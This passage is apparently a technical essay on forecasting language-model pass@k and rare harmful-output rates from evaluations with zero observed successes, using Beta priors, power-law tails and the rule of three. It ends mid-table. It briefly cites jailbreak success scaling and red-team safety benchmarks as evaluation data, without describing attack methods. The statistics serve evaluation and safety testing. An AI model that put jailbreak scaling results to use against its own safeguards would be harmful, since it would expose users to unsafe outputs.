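# Handling zero observed successes when extrapolating language model success rates

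## Why problems with no successes decide the forecast

A language model draws its answers at random, word by word, so two attempts at the same problem usually differ, and one may succeed where the other fails. Repeated sampling gives the model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

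The problems behind those two figures vary widely in difficulty. Each problem has its own p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For three sample problems that Chen and colleagues printed, the largest Codex model had a p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The model fails the hardest of the three problems 199 times in 200 on average, but it has about a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

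The average of this chance over all problems is pass@k, or coverage, which is the expected share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The expected share left unsolved, R(k), is the average of (1 − p)^k.

These definitions depend on two conditions. The first is that p describes a whole testing set-up, not the model alone. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that a new length limit, answer parser or scorer changes what is being measured. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, does so too. For one smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The second condition is that attempts are independent. If they tend to repeat the same mistake, 1 − (1 − p)^k is an upper bound and real coverage is lower, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows.

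Evaluators often want to know pass@k for a k far above the number of attempts they can run. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 from an average budget of 1 to 100 attempts per problem. Some people who need such forecasts care about capability and want to know whether a model that fails at a hard mathematics problem today would solve it with enough tries, or how many attempts per problem a training run needs before the hard problems yield any success to learn from.

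Other researchers study harm, and count a dangerous output as a "success". Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common various behaviours are under realistic prompts, but it loses resolution once the events become rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). In tests of models fine-tuned to write secure code, two thousand samples per model typically contain no failures, but *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a count of zero does not give the failure rate.

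### Two simple estimators

As long as k is no larger than n, the number of attempts made per problem, nobody needs a forecast. Chen and colleagues gave an estimator that is unbiased, meaning right on average. For a problem with c successes in n attempts it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. Pick k of the n recorded attempts at random and check whether they include a success. Any such subset is itself a fair sample of k attempts, so the check is right on average, and averaging it over every possible subset keeps it right while removing noise. Of the C(n, k) subsets, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, which gives the formula. With one success in ten attempts, for example, half of all subsets of five include the success, and the estimate of pass@5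 is 50%.

When k = n, the only subset is the full set of n attempts, so the estimate is 1 for a problem with any success and 0 for a problem with none. The average over problems is then 1 − q0, where q0 is the share of problems with no success in n attempts. When k > n, there are no subsets of size k to average over, so the formula is undefined.

Walder and Karkhanis prove that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k when k exceeds the number of samples n. The expected value of anything computed from the number of successes c is a weighted sum of terms p^c (1 − p)^(n − c), where p is the success rate, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. But pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k, so the two cannot agree at every p. For example, when n = 1, the expected value of any estimate is a straight line in p, while pass@2 is the curve 2p − p².

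The obvious way round is to accept some bias and plug the observed success rate into the formula for coverage:

1 − (1 − c/n)^k

The plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, uses c successes in n attempts to forecast the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It can be computed for any k, but Chen and colleagues warned against it because it consistently underestimates. For a problem with p = 0.01, the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 63%, but the plug-in estimate from 100 attempts averages only 47%. At k = 10,000 the true chance is practically 100%, but the estimate averages 63% and rises no further as k grows. This is because the first 100 attempts all fail in 37% of cases, which makes c/n zero and the forecast zero for every k.

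Using the plug-in estimate means assuming that every zero-count problem is impossible, and any problem with at least one success in 100 attempts gets a forecast of nearly 1 at k = 10,000. For large k, the average forecast over the whole set is therefore about 1 − q0, the share of problems the model has already solved, which amounts to predicting no further progress.

### One known number and one unknown

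A problem that is still unsolved after k attempts must have been unsolved after the first n. Simple as it is, this organises the whole subject. For a single problem it means that the chance of k straight failures splits into two factors:

(1 − p)^k = (1 − p)^n × (1 − p)^(k − n)

Now average over the problems. The first factor averages to q0. The second factor needs more care, because the problems that survive n failures are not typical of the set. A problem survives with probability (1 − p)^n, so the survivors lean towards low values of p, and the second factor has to be averaged over them alone. The result is

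R(k) = q0 × E[(1 − p)^(k − n) given zero successes in n]

where E stands for the average. The identity is exact and needs nothing beyond independent attempts. Its first factor is visible in the data, give or take sampling error. The second is the chance that a problem which has failed n times will fail another k − n times, and a column of identical zeros gives no direct reading of it.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 attempts at each of 100 problems, the model never succeeds on 30 of them, and the evaluator wants to forecast coverage at k = 10,000.

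The forecast depends almost entirely on the 30 problems with no successes. Even if one of the 70 solved problems had a p of only 0.001 and was solved by luck, the chance that it would go unsolved in 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000. For simplicity, the table assumes that all 30 unsolved problems have the same p.

| p of the 30 zero-count problems | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Chance of no success in 9,900 more | Coverage at k = 10,000 |
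|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 91% | 73% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 37% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 0.005% | nearly 100% |

In every row, a zero count is the likely outcome for such a problem. The forecasts run from 70% to nearly 100%.

Singh and Singh give general limits for R(k), which lies between q0^(k/n) and q0. It reaches the upper limit when every zero-count problem is impossible, and the lower limit when all the problems in the set are equally hard. Here the lower limit is 0.3^100, which has 52 zeros after the decimal point. That extreme is unrealistic, because the counts for 100 equally hard problems would cluster around one success in 100, and real benchmarks look nothing like that. But coverage can come very close to 100% even when the problems aren't equally hard, as the last row of the table shows.

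Sampling error also affects q0. If the 100 problems are a random sample from a larger population, the exact 95% interval for the underlying share runs from about 21% to 40%, and more problems would narrow it. The second factor can lie anywhere between almost 0 and 1.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) provide measured values for the identity in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, with 5 attempts per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate, later run. An unsafe response counts as a "success" here. After 5 attempts, 4,923 prompts had produced none, so q0 was 86%. Of these, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the longer run, so the second factor, which could not be measured from the first 5 attempts, was about 0.84. A plug-in forecast from the short run would have predicted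 13.5% coverage at 150 attempts, the share of prompts that had already produced an unsafe response, but actual coverage was 27%.

The average rate of unsafe responses was almost the same in the two runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. The average depends mostly on prompts that fail often, and 5 attempts are enough to find those. Coverage at a large k depends on the prompts that fail rarely, so an evaluation can get the average almost exactly right and still miss half of the prompts that can go wrong. The 790 may include some false alarms, because an automated judge labelled the responses. Its labels matched a human's on 80% of a sample, and over 150 attempts one mistaken flag is enough to turn a zero count into a positive one. Strictly, p here is the chance that the judge flags a response.

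### The band between 1/k and 1/n

In the table, nearly all the change happens as p rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. The pattern is general because, for small p, the chance of n straight failures is close to e^(−np), which stays near 1 while p is well below 1/n and falls toward 0 once p is well above it. The chance of k straight failures changes in the same way around 1/k. With n = 100 and k = 10,000, 1/n is 0.01 and 1/k is 0.0001.

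A problem with p well above 1/n almost always has at least one success in n attempts. At p = 0.05, for example, only 0.6% of problems have no success in 100 attempts. A problem with p well below 1/k will almost certainly stay unsolved through all k attempts, so it makes no difference to this forecast whether its p is one in ten million or exactly zero. Problems with p between these two ranges often have no success in n attempts, but k attempts would solve most of them. The forecast therefore depends on how many of the 30 zero-count problems are in this middle range rather than below it.

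The data provide little evidence about whether a problem with no successes has a p of zero or just a very small one. Singh and Singh point out that a problem's p has only a weak effect on the counts while np is small, but matters for R(k) as soon as kp is around one. Suppose the 30 problems in the example have a p of 0.0001 instead of zero. Coverage at 10,000 attempts rises from 70% to 89%, but the evaluator's 3,000 attempts at those problems would produce only 0.3 extra successes on average. About three times in four they would produce none, and the evaluator's record would be the same as if p were zero.

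The band widens as k grows relative to n, so a forecast for twice the attempts is fairly safe, but one for a hundred times the attempts is not. Singh and Singh treat the share of failures inside the band only as a warning sign, because the remaining counts are sometimes enough to determine the forecast. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, 87 of 140 competitive-programming problems in public data had no successes.

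### How the left tail produces power laws

The left tail of the distribution of p, the part close to zero, determines how many problems lie below some very small p, and its shape determines how fast R(k) falls. Researchers discovered this link through a puzzle. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues, working on mathematics problems, and a separate team, working on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), both found that coverage approached 100% along a power law. Specifically, minus the logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals R(k) once R(k) is small, fell in proportion to k raised to a negative power. Yet the chance that any single problem remains unsolved is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

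Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed in February 2025 that both can be true at once. On each problem separately, failures did fall exponentially. The power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. Let the density of p, which describes how thickly problems are spread over its possible values, behave like C p^(a − 1) near zero, where C is now just a constant. Then for large k

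R(k) ≈ C Γ(a) k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, the usual extension of the factorial to fractions. The number a is the tail exponent. A small a means that problems pile up close to zero.

R(k) is the integral of (1 − p)^k times the density. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is negligible except where p is of the order of 1/k or smaller, and there it is close to e^(−kp). So only the density near zero matters, and R(k) is approximately the integral of C p^(a − 1) e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp turns this into C k^(−a) times the integral that defines Γ(a), so R(k) is approximately C Γ(a) k^(−a). As a check, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C and a are both 1, and the formula gives 1/k, while the exact answer is 1/(k + 1).

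After k attempts, the model has solved most of the problems with p above 1/k and few of those below. The unsolved share should therefore be roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, which for this density is (C/a) k^(−a). When a is between 0 and 1, this estimate is within about 13% of the formula. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k, but the unsolved share falls only as a power law because the remaining problems are increasingly those with very small p.

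Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If R(k) falls like A k^(−a), the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(a)) p^(a − 1), provided that the density is well-behaved there and that no share of the problems has p exactly zero. Levi (2025), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived the same link by assuming that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. The unsolved share then decays as a power law, with exponents of about 0.35 for three small models on mathematics problems.

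The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues list are also low. For the Pythia family of open models on 128 mathematics problems, they rise from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. For text jailbreaks of commercial models, they range from 0.26 to 0.49. Progress is slow at such exponents. According to *When More Sampling Hurts*, halving the unsolved share multiplies the attempts needed by 2^(1/a), where a is the exponent. For an exponent of 0.37, that is about 6.5 times as many attempts.

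If a power law already holds at n attempts, it also determines the missing factor in the identity, R(k)/R(n) = (n/k)^a. In the example with 30 zero counts, an exponent of 0.2 gives coverage of 88% at k = 10,000, and an exponent of 0.5 gives 97%. These estimates span a much narrower range than the original 70% to nearly 100%, but the narrowing comes entirely from an assumption about problems the model has never solved.

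That assumption can fail in either direction. One model in the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was jailbroken on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. It had no heavy left tail, and its unsolved share fell faster than any power law. The opposite mistake, overestimating coverage, is easier to make. Kazdan and colleagues describe an unsolved share that is the sum of two power laws, a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. The large term dominates over the first n attempts, so a curve fitted there follows it closely. When k is large, the slower term dominates, and the fitted curve predicts far more coverage than the model will achieve.

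## What a zero count says about a single problem

Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a problem. If its success probability is p, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100. As a function of p, this is called the likelihood, and statisticians use it to compare how well different values of p fit the result. The likelihood is 1 at p = 0 and falls as p increases, so the best-fitting value is zero.

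The likelihood is 0.90 at p = 0.001, 0.37 at p = 0.01, 0.05 at p = 0.03 and 0.00003 at p = 0.1. A hundred failures are therefore strong evidence against a p of 0.1 but hardly any against a p of 0.001.

In *First time seeing a rare event*, John D. Cook makes a related distinction between absolute and relative accuracy. After many failures and no successes, an estimate of zero is very accurate in absolute terms, because p can't be far above zero, but we can have no confidence in its relative accuracy. Forecasts for large k need relative accuracy because they depend on the product kp, so a tenfold error in p affects them as much as a tenfold error in the number of attempts, k.

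### The rule of three

The usual way to turn a zero count into a number is to look for the largest p that the record does not make implausible. Call it u, and choose it so that n straight failures would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact 95% upper bound. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* approximates it by taking logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − u is close to −u when u is small, so u is about 3/n. This approximation is known as the rule of three. For n = 100, it gives 0.03, while the exact bound is 0.0295.

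Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, use the exact bound on language models. They sample up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question to test whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before training. If none of 8,192 answers to a question is correct, the upper bound on the model's success rate for that question is about 0.00037.

The interval has no useful lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for models trained to avoid harmful outputs, sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm. After 100 failures, p can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.03, so the chance of at least one success in another 10,000 attempts can be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1. At the upper end, each block of 100 attempts has a 5% chance of containing only failures, so the chance that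 all 10,000 fail is 0.05^100, or about 10^(−130).

Doubling the number of failures only roughly halves the upper bound on p. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) solves the formula for the number of failures needed and uses the result as a rule for when to stop testing. An evaluator needs 299 failures in a row to support the claim that p is below 0.01, and 598 for 0.005. By the same formula, a claim that p is below 0.0001 needs about 30,000. The paper stresses that passing such a test supports the claim that p is below the threshold, never that p is zero.

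The 95% guarantee also applies only to a problem that the evaluator picked before seeing any results. Zero-count problems are singled out because every attempt failed, and the bound can be wrong for all of them. If 1,000 problems all have p = 0.04, about 17 will have no successes in 100 attempts, and the bound of 0.03 will be wrong for all 17. How realistic this case is depends on the success rates of the other problems in the set, which cannot be inferred from a single problem's record.

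### The standard priors near zero

A forecast requires a weight for each value of p between 0 and 0.03, not just an upper bound, and the likelihood is nearly the same for the lower values in that range. In Bayesian statistics, the weights come from a prior, a probability distribution assigned to p before the attempts. The posterior, the distribution after the attempts, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

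The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) prior, with density proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1), because it makes the arithmetic trivial. After n failures and no success, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The parameter b adds imaginary failures to the real ones, so with 100 real failures it hardly matters if b is 1 or less. The failures do not change a, the tail exponent, which is the same in the posterior as in the prior.

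Statisticians have several default values for a, each with a respectable argument behind it.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every value of p between 0 and 1 the same density. It is the default in most textbooks. After n failures and no successes, it gives a 95% probability that p is below about 3/n, which is the rule of three restated as a probability statement about p.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), comes from a rule that Harold Jeffreys devised so that conclusions would not depend on the scale of measurement. An analyst reaches the same conclusions working with p or with its log-odds. The density rises towards both 0 and 1, and the 95% bound after a zero count falls to about 1.9/n. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman trace how Jeffreys moved from seeing such priors as the unique representation of ignorance to treating them as conventions.

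Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposed Beta(1/3, 1/3) because its posterior puts roughly equal probability above and below the observed success rate. With this prior, the 95% upper bound after a zero count is about 1.5/n, which he calls a "rule of three halves". But the posterior has this balance only when the count is neither 0 nor n. After a zero count the observed rate is 0, and no posterior can put probability below that, so the argument gives no reason to prefer 1/3 to any other value.

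Haldane's prior is the limit in which both parameters go to zero. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which has an infinite integral, so it isn't a probability distribution. After at least one success and one failure, the posterior is a valid distribution whose mean is the observed rate. After a zero count, the posterior still has an infinite integral near p = 0, so it gives no probabilities. If we instead use a small positive a and shrink it toward zero, all the posterior probability concentrates at p = 0, which reproduces the plug-in forecast that no unsolved problem will ever be solved.

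Small positive values of a cause a similar but milder problem. Under Beta(0.01, 0.01), a single failed attempt puts 93% of the probability on values of p below 0.001. Kerman considers such conclusions too informative, and cites *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) as a severe criticism of these priors. He also says that no default prior avoids the underlying difficulty. With zero events, the likelihood provides no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so all of that evidence has to come from the prior.

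### The chance of continued failure

The effect of a on a forecast is easiest to see with the uniform prior. After n failures, that prior gives the next attempt a success probability of 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession, and hence a failure probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the next attempt also fails, there are n + 1 failures, and the one after it fails with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3). Multiplying these fractions over k further attempts, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and what remains is

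(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

The chance of unbroken failure falls slowly because every new failure is a reason to think the problem harder than it looked.

For a general a, the posterior density near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1) e^(−np), and the chance of k further failures is the average of e^(−kp) under that density. This average is a ratio of two integrals of the kind that produced the power law, Γ(a)(n + k)^(−a) over Γ(a) n^(−a). The gamma functions cancel:

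chance of no success in k further attempts ≈ (n/(n + k))^a

This is the same factor that a power law gives for the problems still unsolved in a whole set, where n + k is the total number of attempts. Setting it equal to 1/2 gives the median further wait, n(2^(1/a) − 1), which is the number of further attempts needed for a 50% chance of a first success. The mean wait is not a useful summary because it is infinite whenever a is 1 or less.

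The table gives the results of both formulas for a problem with no successes in 100 attempts. The choice a = 0.1 has no well-known name.

| Prior | a | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of no success in 10,000 further attempts | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2.9% | 1% | 100 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 1.9% | 10% | 300 |
| Kerman | 1/3 | 1.5% | 21% | 700 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.6% | 63% | about 102,000 |
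| Limit of Haldane's prior | 0 | 0 | 100% | never |

Changing the prior from uniform to Beta(0.1, 0.1) shrinks the upper bound on p by a factor of five but increases the median wait by a factor of a thousand. Two analysts can therefore roughly agree on the largest plausible p and still disagree about whether the model will solve the problem this week or never. In the example of 100 problems with 30 zero counts, the first four rows give coverage of 99.7%, 97%, 94% and 81% at 10,000 further attempts.

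A single success would remove most of this disagreement, because the analysts disagree about the density near zero and one success rules out most of that region. After one success in 100 attempts, the exponent in the formula rises from a to a + 1. The chance of no further success in 10,000 attempts is then 0.01% under the uniform prior and 0.6% under Beta(0.1, 0.1), so both analysts would expect more successes.

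Measured data do not support any one default prior. In Broadwater and Broadwater's safety benchmark, 84% of the prompts that produced no unsafe response in 5 attempts also produced none in 150 more. The uniform prior implies only 4%, the Jeffreys prior 18%, and Beta(0.1, 0.1) about 70%.

Even the uniform prior can also be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues tested a small open reasoning model on a set of dice puzzles, and 52% were still unsolved after 1,024 attempts, but none were after 8,192. Under the uniform prior, about an eighth of the remaining puzzles would still have been unsolved. An evaluator with only one row of zeros can't tell whether the prior is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The natural remedy is to estimate *a* from the other problems, but that needs data that a single problem doesn't provide.

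### A log-uniform prior and its cut-off

Someone who has no idea how hard a problem is might prefer to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that p is as likely to lie between 10^(−5) and 10^(−4) as between 10^(−2) and 10^(−1). This is the log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/p. Near zero it has the same shape as Haldane's prior, and its integral is also infinite. The standard fix is to cut the prior off at some smallest value, ε.

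When ε is far below 1/(n + k), the chance of k further failures is approximately

1 − ln((n + k)/n) / (ln(1/(nε)) − 0.58)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.58 is Euler's constant, rounded. For n = 100 and k = 10,000 the numerator is 4.6. The denominator depends on ε and has no limit, so the forecast can be pushed as close to 100% as anyone likes. With ε at 10^(−4), where a direct calculation has to replace the approximation, the chance of continued failure is 5%. It rises to 47% at 10^(−6), 65% at 10^(−8) and 79% at 10^(−12).

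The 100 failures give almost no help in choosing ε. A run of 100 failures has a probability of 62% under the prior with a cut-off of 10^(−6) and 81% under the prior with a cut-off of 10^(−12), a ratio of only 1.3. The slight preference is always for the lower cut-off, all the way down to zero.

Knowledge of how language models work doesn't supply a floor either. Wu and colleagues note that, unless the sampling settings exclude some words, a model gives positive probability to every finite answer that the generation rules permit. So p is above zero for any problem with a correct answer of permitted length, but many correct answers are too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. (Sampling settings that exclude unlikely words can make p exactly zero, which requires a different kind of statistical model.) The cut-off is therefore a judgement about how hard the hardest solvable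 problems are, and it should appear in the forecast as one.

### When noninformative priors conflict

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before language model researchers did. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a standard example about contrast agents, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has been given to 167 patients with no reaction, and the problem is to estimate its risk.

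The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and his co-authors then try all symmetric priors Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1, all of which statisticians have regarded as noninformative. The 95% point of the posterior falls from 1.8% at a = 1 toward zero as a approaches 0. With only 10 patients, it would fall from 23.8% toward zero. They conclude that priors that disagree this much after a zero count aren't noninformative in that setting, and that an analysis based on one of them can't be called objective.

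They also object that these priors, being symmetric, put half their probability on values above 0.5. Nobody who has thought about it believes that a new contrast agent has an even chance of harming most of the people who receive it. The argument applies only partly to language models, since a randomly chosen benchmark problem may well have a p above 0.5. It is stronger for a problem known to be very hard, or for a harmful behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid.

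Their remedy is an informative prior, built from what people know about the case. For the contrast agent, they set the prior mean at the old agent's risk and gave p a 95% chance of being below five times that risk. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior meets both conditions. After 167 patients with no events, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value.

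This is better than a default, but a mean and a percentile are not enough to settle a forecast for large k. Kerman repeated the exercise for an adverse event with an observed rate of 0.143%, setting the mean to that rate and the 95% point to five times the mean. He found two Beta distributions that satisfy both conditions, Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4), whose tail exponents differ by a factor of five. Given 100 trials with no event, the first implies an 83% chance of no event in 10,000 more, and the second 44%. The expert's two judgements leave the long-range forecast uncertain by a factor of about two because neither concerns values of p near 1 in 10,000.

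### Which way caution points

Analysts often defend the uniform prior, or the rule of three, as the conservative choice. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in zero counts through a case in which being conservative had the opposite of its intended effect. Casey, the newborn daughter of co-author Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the programme had never recorded a false positive.

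The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. For a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000, using that bound as the rate gives Casey a chance of illness of just under 2%, while using the observed rate of zero makes her illness certain. After consultation with medical experts, the paper settles on a Beta(1, 999) prior and uses the posterior mean of 1 in 14,000, which gives 5.3%. Using the cautious upper bound for the false-positive rate therefore makes Casey's illness seem less likely. The paper recommends instead carrying the full distribution of the false-positive rate, p, through to the quantity on which the decision depends.

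An upper limit on the number of events in another n trials should come from the predictive distribution, which accounts for both uncertainty about p and chance variation. Some writers make a similar mistake here: they reason that if p is at most 3/n, the expected number of events is at most 3, and then treat 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number itself. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects this. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least j events in the next n trials is close to 1/2^j, so the probability of three or fewer is about 94%. Because this is just short of 95%, the paper suggests a "rule of four".

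For repeated sampling, whether a cautious forecast leans toward low or high values of p depends on what the forecast is for. If a team plans to make 10,000 attempts on a hard problem and needs at least one success, the mistake to avoid is expecting a success that never comes, so a cautious forecast gives weight to very small values of p. A high upper bound on p doesn't protect against this mistake, since a forecast made at p = 0.03 would make success look nearly certain. The uniform prior gives a 99% chance of success, making it the most optimistic prior in the table.

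If the "success" is instead a dangerous output, and the team wants assurance that 10,000 uses will produce none, the worse mistake is to underestimate p. The five priors rank in the same order as before, but the uniform prior is now the most pessimistic, and Beta(0.1, 0.1), which gives a 63% chance of no dangerous outputs, is now the riskiest to use.

This kind of assurance takes many tests. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the chance of any dangerous output in k uses is at most 5%. Then (1 − p)^k must be at least 0.95 when p is at its upper bound, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Dividing the logarithms gives n/k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58, so 10,000 uses require about 580,000 clean tests. An analyst who trusts the uniform prior can give the same 5% figure after about 19 clean tests per use, and one who trusts Beta(0.1, 0.1) after only about 1.5, but most of that reduction comes from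 the prior.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead measures a clean result by how far it should shift the odds between a higher harm rate and one half as large. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to be useful when the higher rate is 1%, since 138 clean trials halve the odds of that rate and 458 cut them tenfold. When the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run through all 520 requests multiplies the odds by only 0.77. Even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur's rates are averages over many prompts, not the p of one problem, but the binomial arithmetic is the same, and a clean result is still weaker evidence when the harm is rarer.

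A zero count supports one forecast fairly well, which is a lower bound on the number of further attempts until the first success. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million will stay unseen in a budget of, say, ten generations per prompt. It proposes putting a lower bound on the time until the first unsafe output instead of estimating how probable one is. The formula shows that a lower bound is easier to estimate than an upper bound because it depends much less on the prior. After 100 failures, the number of further attempts that carries a 5% risk of a first success is about 5 under the uniform prior, 11 under Jeffreys and 67 under Beta(0.1, 0.1). An upper bound, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of success, is 1,900 under the uniform prior and about 10^15 under Beta(0.1, 0.1).

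Early successes come from values of p not far below 1/n, where 100 attempts provide some evidence, while late ones come from values too small for 100 attempts to distinguish from zero. A rough prior is therefore enough for a safety team that only wants to know how soon a success might occur, but not for a team that wants a guarantee that one eventually will.

### Where the uniform prior is harmless

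Whether a default prior matters depends on the quantity it is used to calculate. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k gives unstable rankings of language models when attempts are few. They propose ranking models by the posterior mean of their success probability, averaged over questions, and recommend the uniform prior, which is a sound choice for that purpose.

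For a question with c successes in n attempts, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Averaged over the questions, this becomes

1/(n + 2) + (n/(n + 2)) × average accuracy

Every model in the comparison has the same n, so their scores are all shifted and slightly compressed in the same way, and their order can't change. In tests on four mathematics competitions with up to 80 attempts per question, this ranking stabilized after fewer attempts than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. After 80 attempts, a zero-count question contributes 1/82 to the average, compared with zero under plain accuracy. This error is at most about one percentage point and is the same for every model.

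The constant that was harmless in the ranking dominates when the same posterior is used to forecast coverage at large k. If a model fails all 80 attempts on every question of a 30-question competition, its estimated accuracy is 1.2%, and it correctly ranks last. But the same uniform prior gives each question a chance of only 81/10,081, or 0.8%, of remaining unsolved after 10,000 further attempts, so the forecast coverage is 99.2% for a model that has never solved a question. Hariri and colleagues make no such forecast, but they do describe the uniform prior as a conservative starting point, and it is not conservative for coverage at large k.

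They also suggest using an older model's results on the same questions as the prior for a newer one. In simulations this improved the rankings when attempts were few, as long as the old results didn't outweigh the new. But it doesn't fix the long-range forecast. Their method adds the old successes and failures to the uniform prior's starting counts of one each, so if the older model also failed all D of its attempts, the new prior is Beta(1, 1 + D). The extra failures lengthen the median wait but leave the first parameter, a, at 1.

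## Zero counts as censored data

The other problems can help estimate the tail exponent a, but the zero-count problems have to stay in the calculation because they provide most of the evidence about the left tail. Anyone fitting a distribution of p to the whole set must therefore decide what to enter for a problem with no successes. Its observed rate, c/n, is 0, but its true p may be anything from 0 to about 3/n.

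Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that the value lies beyond some limit. If a blood test can't detect lead below a certain concentration, a negative result is left-censored because the true value is somewhere below that limit. If a medical trial ends while a patient is still alive, the survival time is right-censored because it is longer than the trial.

A zero count can be treated as censored data in two ways. As a measurement of the success rate p, it is left-censored, because we know that p is small but not how small. It is also a right-censored waiting time. If the first success occurs on attempt T, then after n failures we know only that T is greater than n. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* uses such waiting times. Each prompt has a limit C on the number of responses sampled from it, and the data contain the smaller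 of T and C. Both descriptions of a zero count give the same likelihood, (1 − p)^n, so neither contains more information, but they lead to different methods.

Censoring can also happen within a single attempt. When a model reaches its length limit, it stops in the middle of its reasoning, and most graders mark the answer wrong. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats such responses as right-censored, because we don't know how long they would have run or whether the answer would have been correct. If most of a hundred failures are cut-off responses, they are therefore weak evidence of what the model would do with a higher limit. They are still valid evidence about p, which is defined here with the length limit in place.

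### Leaving the zeros out or filling them in

The simplest way to fit a Beta distribution is to treat each observed success rate c/n as the exact p and choose the parameters that make these values most probable. If any count is zero, this calculation has no sensible answer, because the Beta density at p = 0 is infinite when the parameter a is below 1 and zero when a is above 1. An analyst may then drop the zero-count problems or assign each a small made-up value. A common choice is 1/(2n), halfway between zero and the smallest positive rate observable in n attempts.

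An example with a known answer shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose p follows a Beta(0.24, 1) distribution, with density 0.24 p^(−0.76) between 0 and 1. After 100 attempts, 30% of problems have no success, as in the running example. The table compares the true unsolved share with forecasts that use c/n for the solved problems and treat the other 30% in different ways.

| Treatment of zero-count problems | Unsolved after 200 attempts | Unsolved after 10,000 attempts |
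|---|---|---|
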